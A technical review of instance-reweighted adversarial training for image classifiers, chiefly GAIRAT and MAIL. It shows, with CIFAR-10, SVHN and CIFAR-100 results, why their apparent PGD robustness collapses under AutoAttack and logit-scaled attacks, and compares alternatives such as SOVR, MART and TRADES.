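The benefit of weighting depends on how many extra steps the attack takes after the first mistake. The original FAT schedule, with at most two extra steps, did not cause robust overfitting, and adding weights to it neither helped nor hurt. The GAIRAT paper therefore uses a longer schedule, with up to six extra steps. It suggests that FAT with few extra steps increases robustness slowly, so guarded examples never become numerous enough to crowd out the others. This fits the paper's account of overfitting, though gentler variants might prevent overfitting for other reasons.

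In the TRADES version the weight goes elsewhere. TRADES adds a penalty to the loss on natural examples, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the method, explains that the penalty pushes the decision boundary away from the data. GAIR-TRADES multiplies only the natural loss by the weight:

$$\omega_i N_i + \beta D_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the cross-entropy loss on the natural example, and the penalty $D_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the example and its variant. The constant β controls the strength of the penalty and equals 6 in the experiments. Neither the attack nor the penalty uses the label, so the GAIRAT paper argues that the training signal comes mainly from the natural example.

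A guarded example's label has almost no effect on training, because only the natural loss contains the label, and that loss has a weight close to zero when κ = 10. The penalty still trains the network to give the picture and its variant the same prediction, whether or not that prediction is right.

This weighting can go wrong when a misclassified picture has a high step count, like the cat picture at (0.4, 0.5) that scored κ = 8 under TRADES. With λ = −1, its weight before normalisation is σ(−8), or about 0.0003, so the network would learn almost nothing from that picture.

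The printed algorithm for GAIR-TRADES also seems to contain a mistake. It normalises the weights to add up to one, but sums the penalty over the batch without dividing by the batch size. With equal weights, this would make the penalty $m$ times as strong as in TRADES. The formula should presumably average the penalty instead.

A test with MART, another form of adversarial training, suggests that it matters where the weight is applied. MART has a penalty much like that of TRADES, multiplied by one minus the probability of the true class on the natural picture. Replacing this factor with GAIRAT's weight changed little, but applying the weight to the cross-entropy loss of the variants instead improved accuracy under PGD-20.

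### The 2021 results under PGD

GAIRAT appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. Its main experiment trained WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0. The table gives the median test accuracy over five runs. PGD+ is a stronger version of PGD that uses five random starts.

| Method | Saved version | Natural | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Best | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
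| FAT | Best | 89.16% | 51.24% | 46.14% |
| GAIRAT | Best | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |
| GAIR-FAT | Best | 88.59% | 56.21% | 53.50% |
| Adversarial training | Last | 86.62% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
| FAT | Last | 88.18% | 46.79% | 45.80% |
| GAIRAT | Last | 85.49% | 53.76% | 50.32% |
| GAIR-FAT | Last | 88.44% | 50.64% | 47.51% |

At its best, GAIRAT was 5.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training under PGD-20 but 1.2 points less accurate on natural images. GAIR-FAT was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training on both, by 4.3 and 1.7 points respectively. The paper presents this as evidence that robustness and accuracy need not conflict.

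The claim about robust overfitting has weaker support. Between the best and the last version of the model, accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 5.2 points with ordinary adversarial training and by 4.1 points with GAIRAT. Under the stronger PGD+ attack, the declines were 5.2 and 5.3 points. GAIRAT started from a higher level, but it reduced the late-training decline only under the weaker attack.

The advantage also shrank as PGD became stronger, most clearly in the TRADES experiments on a similar network, WRN-34-10. GAIR-TRADES raised the best PGD-20 accuracy by 6.9 points, from 56.43% to 63.32%, but raised PGD+ accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 54.33% to 56.77%. The team also selected the best versions by their PGD-20 accuracy on the test set, which slightly favours the PGD-20 results.

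Further experiments varied one setting at a time, mostly with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

- A lower λ, which concentrates the weight on examples with low counts, gave higher accuracy under PGD-20 and lower accuracy on natural pictures.
- A shorter burn-in period had the same effect. With a long one, the gain under PGD-20 was slight and natural accuracy did not suffer.
- All three weight functions cost about the same natural accuracy, but the tanh function gave the best results under PGD-20.

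The tanh function is a steeper sigmoid, so it makes the weights more unequal. In all three comparisons, then, accuracy under PGD-20 increased when the weights were more unequal or applied for longer. GAIRAT also beat ordinary adversarial training under PGD-20 with two other architectures, with several learning-rate schedules and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. It also improved natural accuracy on SVHN.

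All of these comparisons used PGD, the same kind of attack that generated the training variants and supplied the step counts. The ranking tends to reverse under AutoAttack, and *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) describes GAIRAT and similar methods as more vulnerable than unweighted adversarial training.

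## Why the reweighted models fail against stronger attacks

GAIRAT was more robust than ordinary adversarial training in the 2021 results, but the attacks used there all tried to increase the cross-entropy loss. When an attack uses a slightly modified version of that loss, GAIRAT is less robust than ordinary adversarial training.

### Multiplying the logits by ten

Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, attacked GAIRAT with PGD but multiplied all the logits by a constant $s$ before the softmax. PGD uses the scaled logits only to choose its steps, so the network under attack stays the same. Multiplying its logits by a positive number would not change its top class anyway.

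With $s = 10$, GAIRAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. For ordinary adversarial training, accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%, so the scaled attack seemed weaker than the normal one. That rise is hard to interpret because the unscaled figures come from the GAIRAT paper and the scaled ones from Hitaj and colleagues' runs, so they may describe different trained networks. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai and colleagues later compared several weighting methods and ran the attack on their own networks with $s$ from 0.1 to 100. GAIRAT's accuracy again tended to fall as $s$ increased.

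A constant factor matters because of how the softmax combines the wrong classes. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the scaled logits is

$$\nabla_x \ell = s \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \, \nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ after scaling. Each term gives the direction that raises one rival's logit relative to the true class, and $p_k$ determines how much that direction counts. PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient, so the $s$ in front has no effect. But $s$ also changes the ratio between any two rivals' probabilities, which is $e^{s(z_j - z_k)}$.

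Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0, the closest rival has 0.8, and the other eight classes have 0.5 each. Without scaling, the closest rival gets only 14% of the weight among the nine rivals, so the other eight, which are less promising targets, mostly determine the direction of each step. With $s = 10$, the closest rival gets 72%, and each PGD step is aimed mainly at raising its logit above the true class's.

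Ordinary adversarial training produces larger gaps between logits, so scaling can make the softmax saturate. If the true class leads by 7, it leads by 70 after scaling, and each other class's probability is at most about $10^{-30}$. At the precision neural networks normally use, the true class's probability then rounds to exactly one, and the part of the gradient that would lower its logit disappears. Once the scaled lead passes about 100, the other classes' probabilities also round to zero, and PGD cannot move. This could explain why scaling weakened the attack on the ordinary network. Croce and Hein's network with very large logits had the same problem without scaling.

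### Why more steps did not reveal the weakness

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* tested PGD with between 10 and 100 steps, and concluded that the attack had converged because accuracy levelled off. The step size was 2.5% of the budget, so the 10-step attack could move a pixel by only a quarter of the budget. The 100-step attack could use the full budget, but it still tried to increase the same loss as the shorter attacks.

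Convergence means that the loss has stopped rising. It does not mean that the attack has found a misclassified variant if one exists, because the variant with the highest cross-entropy loss may still be correctly classified. Suppose two variants of the same picture lie within the budget:

| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the closest rival | 0.089 | 0.35 |
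| Probability of each other class | 0.089 | 0.044 |
| Prediction | Right | Wrong |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| Loss with logits multiplied by 10 | 0.003 | 1.74 |

An attack on the ordinary loss moves toward A, and more steps only bring it closer. The picture then counts as robust, even though B is a successful attack. After scaling, B has a much higher loss than A.

Kanai and colleagues' results fit this account. On a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, GAIRAT's accuracy fell only 1.1 percentage points, from 63.1% under one step of FGSM to 62.0% under 100 steps of PGD, compared with a drop of 5.1 points for ordinary adversarial training. A better choice of step size does not remove GAIRAT's advantage either. When Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its own step size but keeps the cross-entropy loss, GAIRAT's accuracy was still higher, at 50.95%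 against 47.70%.

An attack called SPSA gives further evidence. It estimates which way to change the input by comparing the network's outputs at random nearby points. Because it doesn't use the network's gradients directly, it should normally be weaker than PGD. This was true for ordinary adversarial training, where accuracy was 56.8% under SPSA and 52.5% under PGD, but GAIRAT's accuracy was 47.4% under SPSA and 62.0% under PGD. Kanai and colleagues conclude that GAIRAT masks its gradients, and Wang and colleagues suspect the same.

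The masking seems to be specific to cross-entropy. When Kanai and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on a logit difference instead, GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 40.0%, lower than under SPSA. The gradients of the individual logits must therefore contain useful information that cross-entropy combines badly. Kanai and colleagues also found that GAIRAT had the smallest cross-entropy gradients of all the methods they compared, although the gradients of its logits could be much larger. We would expect this if the directions towards different rival classes partly cancel out. They think the small gradients explain GAIRAT's robustness to PGD, but PGD discards the size of the gradient, so a small gradient should weaken the attack only if its direction is also poor.

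### Accuracy under AutoAttack

AutoAttack can find this weakness without anyone having to choose $s$, because one of its attacks uses a logit difference that does not depend on the logits' scale. The table shows CIFAR-10 results from Wang and colleagues, averaged over five runs, and from Kanai and colleagues, averaged over three. PGD runs for 100 steps, and all the attacks use the usual budget.

| Study and network | Training | Natural | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
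|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, ResNet-18 | Ordinary AT | 84.86% | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| | GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| Wang, WRN-32-10 | Ordinary AT | 87.80% | 49.43% | 53.38% | 48.46% |
| | GAIRAT | 86.30% | 58.74% | 45.57% | 40.30% |
| Kanai, PreActResNet-18 | Ordinary AT | 81.6% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| | GAIRAT | 78.7% | 62.0% | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Kanai, WRN-34-10 | Ordinary AT | 85.6% | 55.1% | 54.0% | 51.9% |
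| | GAIRAT | 83.0% | 62.9% | 44.4% | 41.8% |

GAIRAT leads by 6 to 10 percentage points under PGD but trails by 8 to 12 under AutoAttack. It also loses some accuracy on natural images in all four comparisons. The weights therefore made the networks less robust, even though robustness appeared to improve under PGD.

The size of the drop is less certain. In a separate comparison with ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues report an average of 36.32% for GAIRAT under AutoAttack instead of 33.35%. Both figures are well below the 44.90% for ordinary training.

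Kanai and colleagues got this result with milder weighting than in the GAIRAT paper's main experiments, so an extreme choice of weights does not explain it. They used the tanh function with λ = 3, rather than 0 or −1. At this setting, examples with counts up to 7 keep nearly their full weight, but a count of 10 still gives a weight of only 0.018, so the guarded examples have very little influence.

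The deficit also appears on other datasets and at larger budgets. Kanai and colleagues report that on SVHN, AutoAttack accuracy was 37.6% for GAIRAT and 45.6% for ordinary training, and on CIFAR-100 it was 19.8% and 23.7%. When they raised the budget on CIFAR-10 to 12/255 without retraining the PreActResNet-18 networks, accuracy was 19% for GAIRAT and 28.6% for ordinary training.

Weights based on the step count also hurt other forms of adversarial training, though less severely. In Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments, these weights lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES from 48.10% to 44.40% and that of MART from 48.40% to 46.00%. The penalty that both methods add to the loss may limit the drop in accuracy.

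### The model with 59.64%

The RobustBench leaderboard lists a much higher AutoAttack accuracy under GAIRAT's name, 59.64%, in 35th place as of April 2026. This figure belongs to GAIR-RST, a model that Jingfeng Zhang's team trained on 500,000 extra pictures with labels from another classifier. They took the extra pictures and most of the method from robust self-training (RST), which *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* introduced in 2019. RST uses the TRADES objective, and GAIR-RST changes its penalty:

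$$N_i + \beta\left[\omega_i D_i^{\mathrm{PGD}} + (1-\omega_i) D_i^{\mathrm{CW}}\right]$$

Here $N_i$ is again the loss on the natural example, and the two divergences compare the model's predictions on that example with its predictions on a PGD variant and a Carlini-Wagner variant.

The two weights in GAIR-RST's penalty add up to one for every example, so attackable and guarded examples get the same total weight. A low step count gives more weight to the PGD variant, and a high count gives more to the Carlini-Wagner variant. Because GAIR-RST trains on the type of attack that does most damage to GAIRAT and does not neglect guarded examples, its accuracy is weak evidence about the weighting that GAIRAT uses.

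GAIR-RST also barely improves on the unweighted RST model, which uses the same architecture and extra images and scores 59.53%, 0.11 points lower. According to RobustBench, GAIR-RST was tested with a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. In Kanai and colleagues' tests of ordinary adversarial training, AutoAttack accuracy fell by about five percentage points for each 1/255 added to the budget. At that rate, the smaller budget alone would raise accuracy by about half a point, which is more than GAIR-RST's lead.

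### Is the training attack to blame?

Zhang's team knew that GAIRAT did less well under other attacks. In an appendix to the GAIRAT paper, they report that a Carlini-Wagner attack lowers the accuracy of both GAIRAT and ordinary adversarial training to around 40%. They blame a mismatch between the training and test attacks, and argue that a defence trained on one attack cannot be expected to resist all others.

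If this were the whole explanation, both methods should lose about the same amount of accuracy, because both train on PGD variants. Later measurements match the 40% figure for GAIRAT but not for ordinary training. On ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues found 39.86% for GAIRAT and 51.61% for ordinary training, which was more accurate under this attack than under PGD. Kanai and colleagues also found a ten-point gap. The appendix gives no exact figures and may refer to networks at the end of training, when robust overfitting lowers the accuracy of ordinary training. That could explain part of the disagreement.

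A narrower version of the mismatch argument is more convincing. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao et al., 2021) reports that reweighted models can do worse than unweighted ones under attacks that were not part of training, and argues that whether an example is safe depends on the attack. If a picture withstands PGD but not a Carlini-Wagner attack, GAIRAT gives it almost no weight, while ordinary training continues to learn from it, so the mismatch would hurt GAIRAT more than ordinary training.

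However, few pictures fit this description in an ordinary adversarially trained network. In Kanai and colleagues' PreActResNet-18, the difference between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack was 4.5 percentage points with ordinary training and 24.3 points with GAIRAT. The weights therefore seem to create most of the mismatch. This could happen if training moves pictures only just beyond the reach of PGD, because their loss hardly counts after that.

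Wang and colleagues argue that errors in the step count give some vulnerable images too little weight. But in Kanai and colleagues' tests, a method that based its weights on predicted probabilities had only 39.6% accuracy against AutoAttack, so replacing the count does not by itself solve the problem.

### Uncertain predictions

Kim, Tack and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training*, attribute the weakness to high-entropy predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes:

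$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With ten classes, the entropy of a model's predicted probabilities ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, when all classes are equally likely. Kim and colleagues found that GAIRAT and MART produce more adversarial variants with high entropy, and they argue that an attack can easily flip their labels.

High entropy helps explain why PGD overestimates GAIRAT's robustness. When the rival classes have similar probabilities, the cross-entropy gradient averages many directions, as in the scaling example. But high entropy cannot by itself make a network less robust. Dividing all the logits by ten would raise the entropy of any non-uniform prediction without moving the decision boundary.

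Entropy can also misrank pictures by how close they are to the decision boundary. Suppose that for one picture a network gives the true class a probability of 0.50, the closest rival 0.40 and the other eight classes 0.0125 each. The entropy is 1.15, and the logit margin between the true class and its closest rival is only 0.22. For another picture, the network gives the true class 0.28 and the other nine classes 0.08 each. The entropy is higher, at 2.18, but so is the logit margin, at 1.25. If the logits change at similar rates around both pictures, the one with the lower entropy is closer to the boundary. Kanai and colleagues make the same general objection and argue that the logit margin is more closely related to robustness.

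### Smaller margins on easy pictures

Kanai and colleagues attacked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures at the end of training and plotted a histogram of the resulting logit margins. Ordinary adversarial training produced two peaks, one of hard pictures with margins near zero and one of easy pictures with large margins. GAIRAT produced a single, sharper peak near zero. Its weights had shrunk the margins of the easy pictures without enlarging those of the hard ones.

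The average margins of the training variants show how large the effect was:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary AT | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 3.66 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 6.96 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 2.41 | 0.68 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 7.55 | 3.91 |

The two peaks do not always appear. On SVHN, ordinary training had two peaks at epoch 100 but only one at epoch 200. GAIRAT's average margin was still about half that of ordinary training.

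A simplified model helps explain why a higher weight on hard pictures achieves so little. Kanai and colleagues consider a single picture and let gradient descent change its logits directly, with a weight $w$ on the cross-entropy loss. As the margin $m$ grows, the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$. With ten classes, this gives

$$\frac{dm}{dt} \approx 10\,w\,e^{-m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \approx \log(10\,w\,t)$$

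after a long training time $t$. Doubling the weight has the same effect as doubling the training time, and adds only $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ to the margin.

Suppose that half the pictures are guarded, with a count of 10, and the rest are attackable, with counts of 6 or less. With λ = 3 and the weights normalised to average one, the attackable pictures get a weight of about 1.96 and the guarded ones about 0.035. In the simplified model, the attackable pictures gain about 0.7 in margin and the guarded ones lose about 3.3, which is almost as much as the average margin of the ordinary PreActResNet-18. These numbers are only a rough guide, because in a real network all pictures share the same parameters and their weights change during training. GAIRAT's histogram suggests that the hard pictures gained even less.

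### Why a small margin is dangerous

The certified lower bound on boundary distance, $M/L$, divides a picture's logit margin by the fastest rate at which it can shrink. Kanai and colleagues use the sum of two Lipschitz constants for $L$. A logit's Lipschitz constant is the most that it can change per unit of $\ell_\infty$ distance. With $L_y$ for the true class and $L_{\max}$ for the largest constant of any class, a correctly classified picture is safe from every attack within the budget if

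$$M > (L_y + L_{\max})\,\varepsilon$$

At the usual budget of 8/255, a natural image with a margin of 3.66 is guaranteed to be safe if the two constants add up to less than about 117. With a margin of 0.26, the same guarantee requires a sum of less than about 8.

A small margin removes this guarantee but does not prove that an attack exists. The margin may also be small only because all the logits are scaled down, which would shrink the Lipschitz constants in proportion. The histograms alone therefore cannot show that smaller margins made GAIRAT more vulnerable.

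Kanai and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing margins with slopes. They used the size of each logit's gradient at the picture in place of its Lipschitz constant, which is hard to compute for deep networks, and counted the pictures whose margin was too small for the bound to guarantee safety. Most methods that favour hard examples had a larger share of such pictures than ordinary adversarial training. Networks with a large share on the test set also tended to have low AutoAttack accuracy. Multiplying the logits by a constant does not affect this share, so a difference in scale cannot explain the result. But a logit may change faster elsewhere within the budget than at the picture, so the true number of pictures without a guarantee could be higher.

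The average margin predicts AutoAttack accuracy less reliably. In the same experiments on PreActResNet-18, Kim and colleagues' entropy-weighted method had an average margin of 2.25, compared with 3.66 for ordinary training. Yet its AutoAttack accuracy was about the same (48.2% against 48.0%). The method adds its entropy weights to a constant, so no example's weight can fall below half the average. The contrast with GAIRAT suggests that giving easy pictures too little weight does more harm than giving hard ones extra weight.

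## Other closeness scores and losses tried in place of the count

The step count takes only a few values and depends on the attack's path, so one remedy is to keep weighting the examples but replace the score. Other researchers have changed the loss, the budget for each picture, or the quantity that training is meant to increase.

### The probabilistic margin

Wang and colleagues define three forms of their probabilistic margin (PM), the gap in predicted probability between the true class and its closest rival:

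- The natural margin uses the network's prediction on the natural example.
- The adversarial margin uses its prediction on the variant that PGD returns after the last step.
- The difference form is the fall in the true class's probability between the natural example and the copy that PGD has reached after κ steps.

They call these scores path-independent because each depends only on the points where the network makes its predictions, not on the route between them. But the attack determines the endpoint of the last two, and the difference form needs the step count to choose that endpoint.

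The difference form can also give a guarded example the same weight as one near the boundary. Suppose an attack lowers the true class's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 at the first mistake for a picture near the boundary, and from 0.80 to 0.70 over all ten steps for a guarded picture. Both pictures score 0.10. Wang and colleagues tested only the other two forms, reasoning that the difference form means much the same as the natural margin but has a different range.

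The adversarial margin can distinguish between pictures whose counts are at the cap. A picture that barely survives the attack might have a margin of 0.02 and a safe one 0.60, although both have a count of 10. The margin also takes almost no extra computation, since training needs the prediction on the final variant anyway. But if PGD stalls, a vulnerable picture can still have a positive margin, just as it can have a high count.

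### From margins to weights

The training method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), turns the margin into a weight with a sigmoid:

$$\omega = \sigma\left(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM} - b)\right)$$

The slope γ controls how fast the weight falls as the margin grows, and the offset $b$ is the margin at which the weight equals one half. MAIL then rescales the weights to average one. As in GAIRAT, all weights equal one until the learning rate first falls, which happens here after 74 epochs.

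Wang and colleagues used a steep function for ordinary adversarial training and a gentle one for TRADES and MART. The table shows the weights before rescaling.

| Margin | Ordinary AT (γ = 10, b = −0.5) | TRADES and MART (γ = 2, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.993 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.0000003 | 0.12 |

Under the steep function, a variant that the network gets confidently wrong has about 150 times the weight of one exactly on the boundary, so the function does not favour pictures near the boundary. The gentle function never gives one picture more than about seven times the weight of another.

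### Swapping the score

To compare the scores, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three base methods, setting the weights from the count or one of the margins. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs, next to their results for the same methods without weights.

| Base method | No weights | Step count | Natural margin | Adversarial margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
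| Ordinary AT | 44.90% | 36.32% | 44.25% | 44.10% |
| MART | 48.40% | 46.00% | 46.70% | 47.20% |
| TRADES | 48.10% | 44.40% | 49.52% | 50.60% |

With ordinary adversarial training, replacing the count with the adversarial margin raises accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, back to about the level of training without weights. MART also does best without weights. Of the three methods, only TRADES does better with them, gaining 2.5 points over its unweighted version. On the larger WRN-32-10, that gain is only half a point (53.90% against 53.40%).

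The experiment also changes the function that turns scores into weights. It uses GAIRAT's tanh for the count and MAIL's sigmoid for the margins, so some of the difference may come from the shape of the weights. In the TRADES row, the weights also apply to different parts of the loss. GAIR-TRADES weights the loss on natural examples, while MAIL weights only the penalty. The 6.2-point gap in that row is therefore weak evidence about the count itself.

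MAIL also has a milder form of GAIRAT's weakness. With ordinary adversarial training as the base, it was 6.3 points more accurate than the unweighted network under 100 steps of PGD, but 2.7 points less accurate under a Carlini-Wagner attack.

### MAIL in other studies

Other groups have mostly found MAIL less robust than training without weights. Kanai and colleagues compared it with ordinary adversarial training, as did Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested the TRADES version of MAIL in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. The table lists the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack.

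| Study | Network | Base method | No weights | MAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Ordinary AT | 44.90% | 44.22% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | Ordinary AT | 48.46% | 47.10% |
| Kanai and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | Ordinary AT | 48.0% | 39.6% |
| Kanai and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | Ordinary AT | 51.9% | 43.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 54.28% | 50.14% |
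| Liu, Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Ordinary AT | 46.33% | 45.16% |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | Ordinary AT | 47.78% | 47.26% |

The drop ranges from half a point to more than eight. One possible reason is the offset, which Kanai and colleagues list as 0.5 instead of −0.5. If neither figure is a misprint, the two studies used very different weights. With an offset of 0.5, a variant on the boundary gets nearly the full weight, and one with a margin of 0.5 still gets half. But the original offset of −0.5 gives correctly classified variants much less weight, so on the evidence from GAIRAT it should have caused the larger drop, and it caused the smaller one.

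How long the weights are applied may matter more. Kanai and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and began applying GAIRAT's weights at epoch 50, before the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. If they used the same schedule for MAIL, they applied its weights for much longer than the original study did. At the end of their training, the average logit margin of MAIL's training variants was 0.03, even lower than GAIRAT's 0.26.

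MAIL did have some advantages in the 2025 comparison. With MAIL, the ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 2.1 points between the best saved version and the last, compared with 5.0 points for ordinary training. The last version was 1.7 points better than the unweighted one. On SVHN, MAIL's best version was also ahead, with 46.26% against 43.02%.

### Changing the loss instead of its weight

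Kanai and colleagues concluded that a weight on the cross-entropy loss is a poor way to enlarge the margins of hard pictures. Their alternative, switching one-vs-the-rest loss (SOVR), gives these pictures a different loss function. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. PGD generates a variant of every picture, as usual.
2. SOVR ranks the variants by logit margin.
3. The $M$% with the smallest margins, including those that the network misclassifies, get the one-vs-the-rest loss, multiplied by a constant λ.
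4. The others keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss with a weight of one.

For the PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $M$ is 40 and λ is 0.4. Ranking the margins adds a negligible amount of computation.

The one-vs-the-rest loss treats the ten logits as ten separate yes-or-no questions:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{OVR}} = \log(1 + e^{-z_y}) + \sum_{k \neq y} \log(1 + e^{z_k})$$

The first term is small when the true class's logit is far above zero, and each of the other terms is small when its rival class's logit is far below zero. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change it. The new loss is never smaller than cross-entropy. For example, when all ten logits are zero, the new loss is $10 \log 2 \approx 6.9$, while cross-entropy is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$.

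The theoretical case for SOVR uses the simplified model from the previous section. There, the margin under cross-entropy grows like $\log(10wt)$, so the weight $w$ only multiplies the training time $t$. With the one-vs-the-rest loss, the logits follow

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \frac{w}{1 + e^{z_y}}, \qquad \frac{dz_k}{dt} = -\frac{w}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

After a long time, $z_y$ is about $\log(wt)$ and every other logit is about $-\log(wt)$, so the margin is about $2\log(wt)$. This is eventually twice the margin under cross-entropy, whatever the two losses' weights. The margin grows larger because the new loss's gradient shrinks exponentially with each logit's distance from zero, which is only half the margin, while the cross-entropy gradient shrinks exponentially with the whole margin.

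The ratio of the margins approaches its limit of two slowly. With ten classes and $wt = 1000$, the margins are 13.8 and 9.2, a ratio of 1.5. In real adversarial training with the new loss on every picture, Kanai and colleagues measured ratios of 1.87 on CIFAR-10 and 1.56 on CIFAR-100.

SOVR, though, applies the loss under quite different conditions, with λ = 0.4 and on variants whose margins are near or below zero. In the simplified model, if the logits all start at zero, the weighted loss raises the margin only 40% as fast as cross-entropy. If the true logit and its rivals are equally far from zero, the weighted loss raises the margin faster than cross-entropy only once the margin exceeds about 5. The theorem therefore does not explain why SOVR should help pictures with small margins.

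Part of the gain might come from training less strongly on difficult pictures, which would fit the evidence that networks can learn the hardest ones only by memorising them. A control run with a cross-entropy weight of 0.4 on the same pictures would test this. But when all logits are zero, the new loss pushes each rival's logit down about twice as hard as cross-entropy does. This stronger push could matter more in a real network, where all pictures share the same parameters, than the simplified model suggests.

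On CIFAR-10, SOVR was 49.4% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for ordinary adversarial training. Under 100 steps of PGD, it was 1.6 points less accurate than ordinary adversarial training. This is the opposite of GAIRAT's pattern, so the gain under AutoAttack is unlikely to come from gradient masking. The average margin of the training variants also rose from 3.66 to 4.34 while the logits' gradients stayed about the same size, so SOVR did more than scale up the logits.

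Which pictures are switched to the new loss matters. When Kanai and colleagues used it on all of them, the network fitted its training variants more closely but generalised less well. They tuned $M$ and λ by grid search, which gives SOVR some advantage over ordinary training, but SOVR was at least comparable to ordinary training at every setting they tried.

### Confidence, distance and entropy

MART, the form of adversarial training that Wang and colleagues used as a base, measures the network's confidence on the natural example. It minimises

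$$-\log p_y(\tilde{x}) - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(\tilde{x})\right) + \lambda \, D \, (1 - p_y(x))$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions on the natural example $x$ and on its variant $\tilde{x}$. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second penalises a high probability for the strongest rival. Only the third depends on the confidence score, so a confidently classified picture loses its penalty but keeps the rest of its loss.

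Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), from 2020, comes closest to measuring boundary distance directly. For each correctly classified picture, it searches for the smallest change that takes the picture across the boundary and trains on the resulting point, so each picture has its own budget. Kanai and colleagues set the upper limit at about 32/255, four times the usual budget, and MMA leaves pictures whose distance from the boundary exceeds that limit out of its adversarial loss. It trains on misclassified pictures without attacking them, and adds an ordinary loss on all natural examples.

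The entropy weighting of Kim and colleagues divides the entropy of the prediction on the variant by the batch average and adds one.

Kanai and colleagues compared all these methods under AutoAttack. They used a PreActResNet-18, except in the second column.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AT | 48.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 23.7% |
| MAIL | 39.6% | 43.3% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
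| MMA | 37.2% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 18.4% |
| MART | 46.9% | 50.4% | 46.9% | 23.9% |
| Entropy weighting | 48.2% | 51.6% | 47.6% | 23.5% |
| SOVR | 49.4% | 53.1% | 48.5% | 24.3% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 23.2% |

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) found that GAIRAT and MAIL beat ordinary training under PGD but did much worse under stronger attacks. It suggests that these methods reduce the influence of less vulnerable examples too much. The results for MART and entropy weighting support this explanation, since both methods keep the adversarial loss at full weight on every picture and stay within about two points of ordinary training.

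MMA's result suggests that the step count is not the only cause of low accuracy, since MMA uses a much better estimate of distance and still has the lowest accuracy in the first two columns. Xu and colleagues also measured only 44.02% for MMA, compared with 53.20% for ordinary training. They point out that MMA minimises the average cross-entropy at the nearest boundary points, which increases the distances only indirectly.

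In three of the four columns, TRADES, which does not distinguish between examples, beats every method that only reweights them. It trails SOVR on CIFAR-10 with both networks and on CIFAR-100, but leads on SVHN. Kanai and colleagues also combined SOVR with TRADES, which gave 49.8% on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network.

### Weights within one picture

Gao and colleagues based their local reweighting on the observation that how vulnerable a training example is depends on the attack. They listed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images most vulnerable to PGD and the 10,000 most vulnerable to a Carlini-Wagner attack, and found that the lists differed. When they used the Carlini-Wagner attack instead of PGD in GAIRAT's training, the network was still weak against that attack.

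The method therefore attacks each picture with both PGD and Carlini-Wagner and trains on both variants. It weights the PGD variant by $2\sqrt{1 - p_y}$, where $p_y$ is the true class's probability on that variant. The weight for the Carlini-Wagner variant uses the probabilistic margin in place of $p_y$. If the two weights total less than 0.1, an additional loss on the same picture makes up the difference, so every picture contributes to training.

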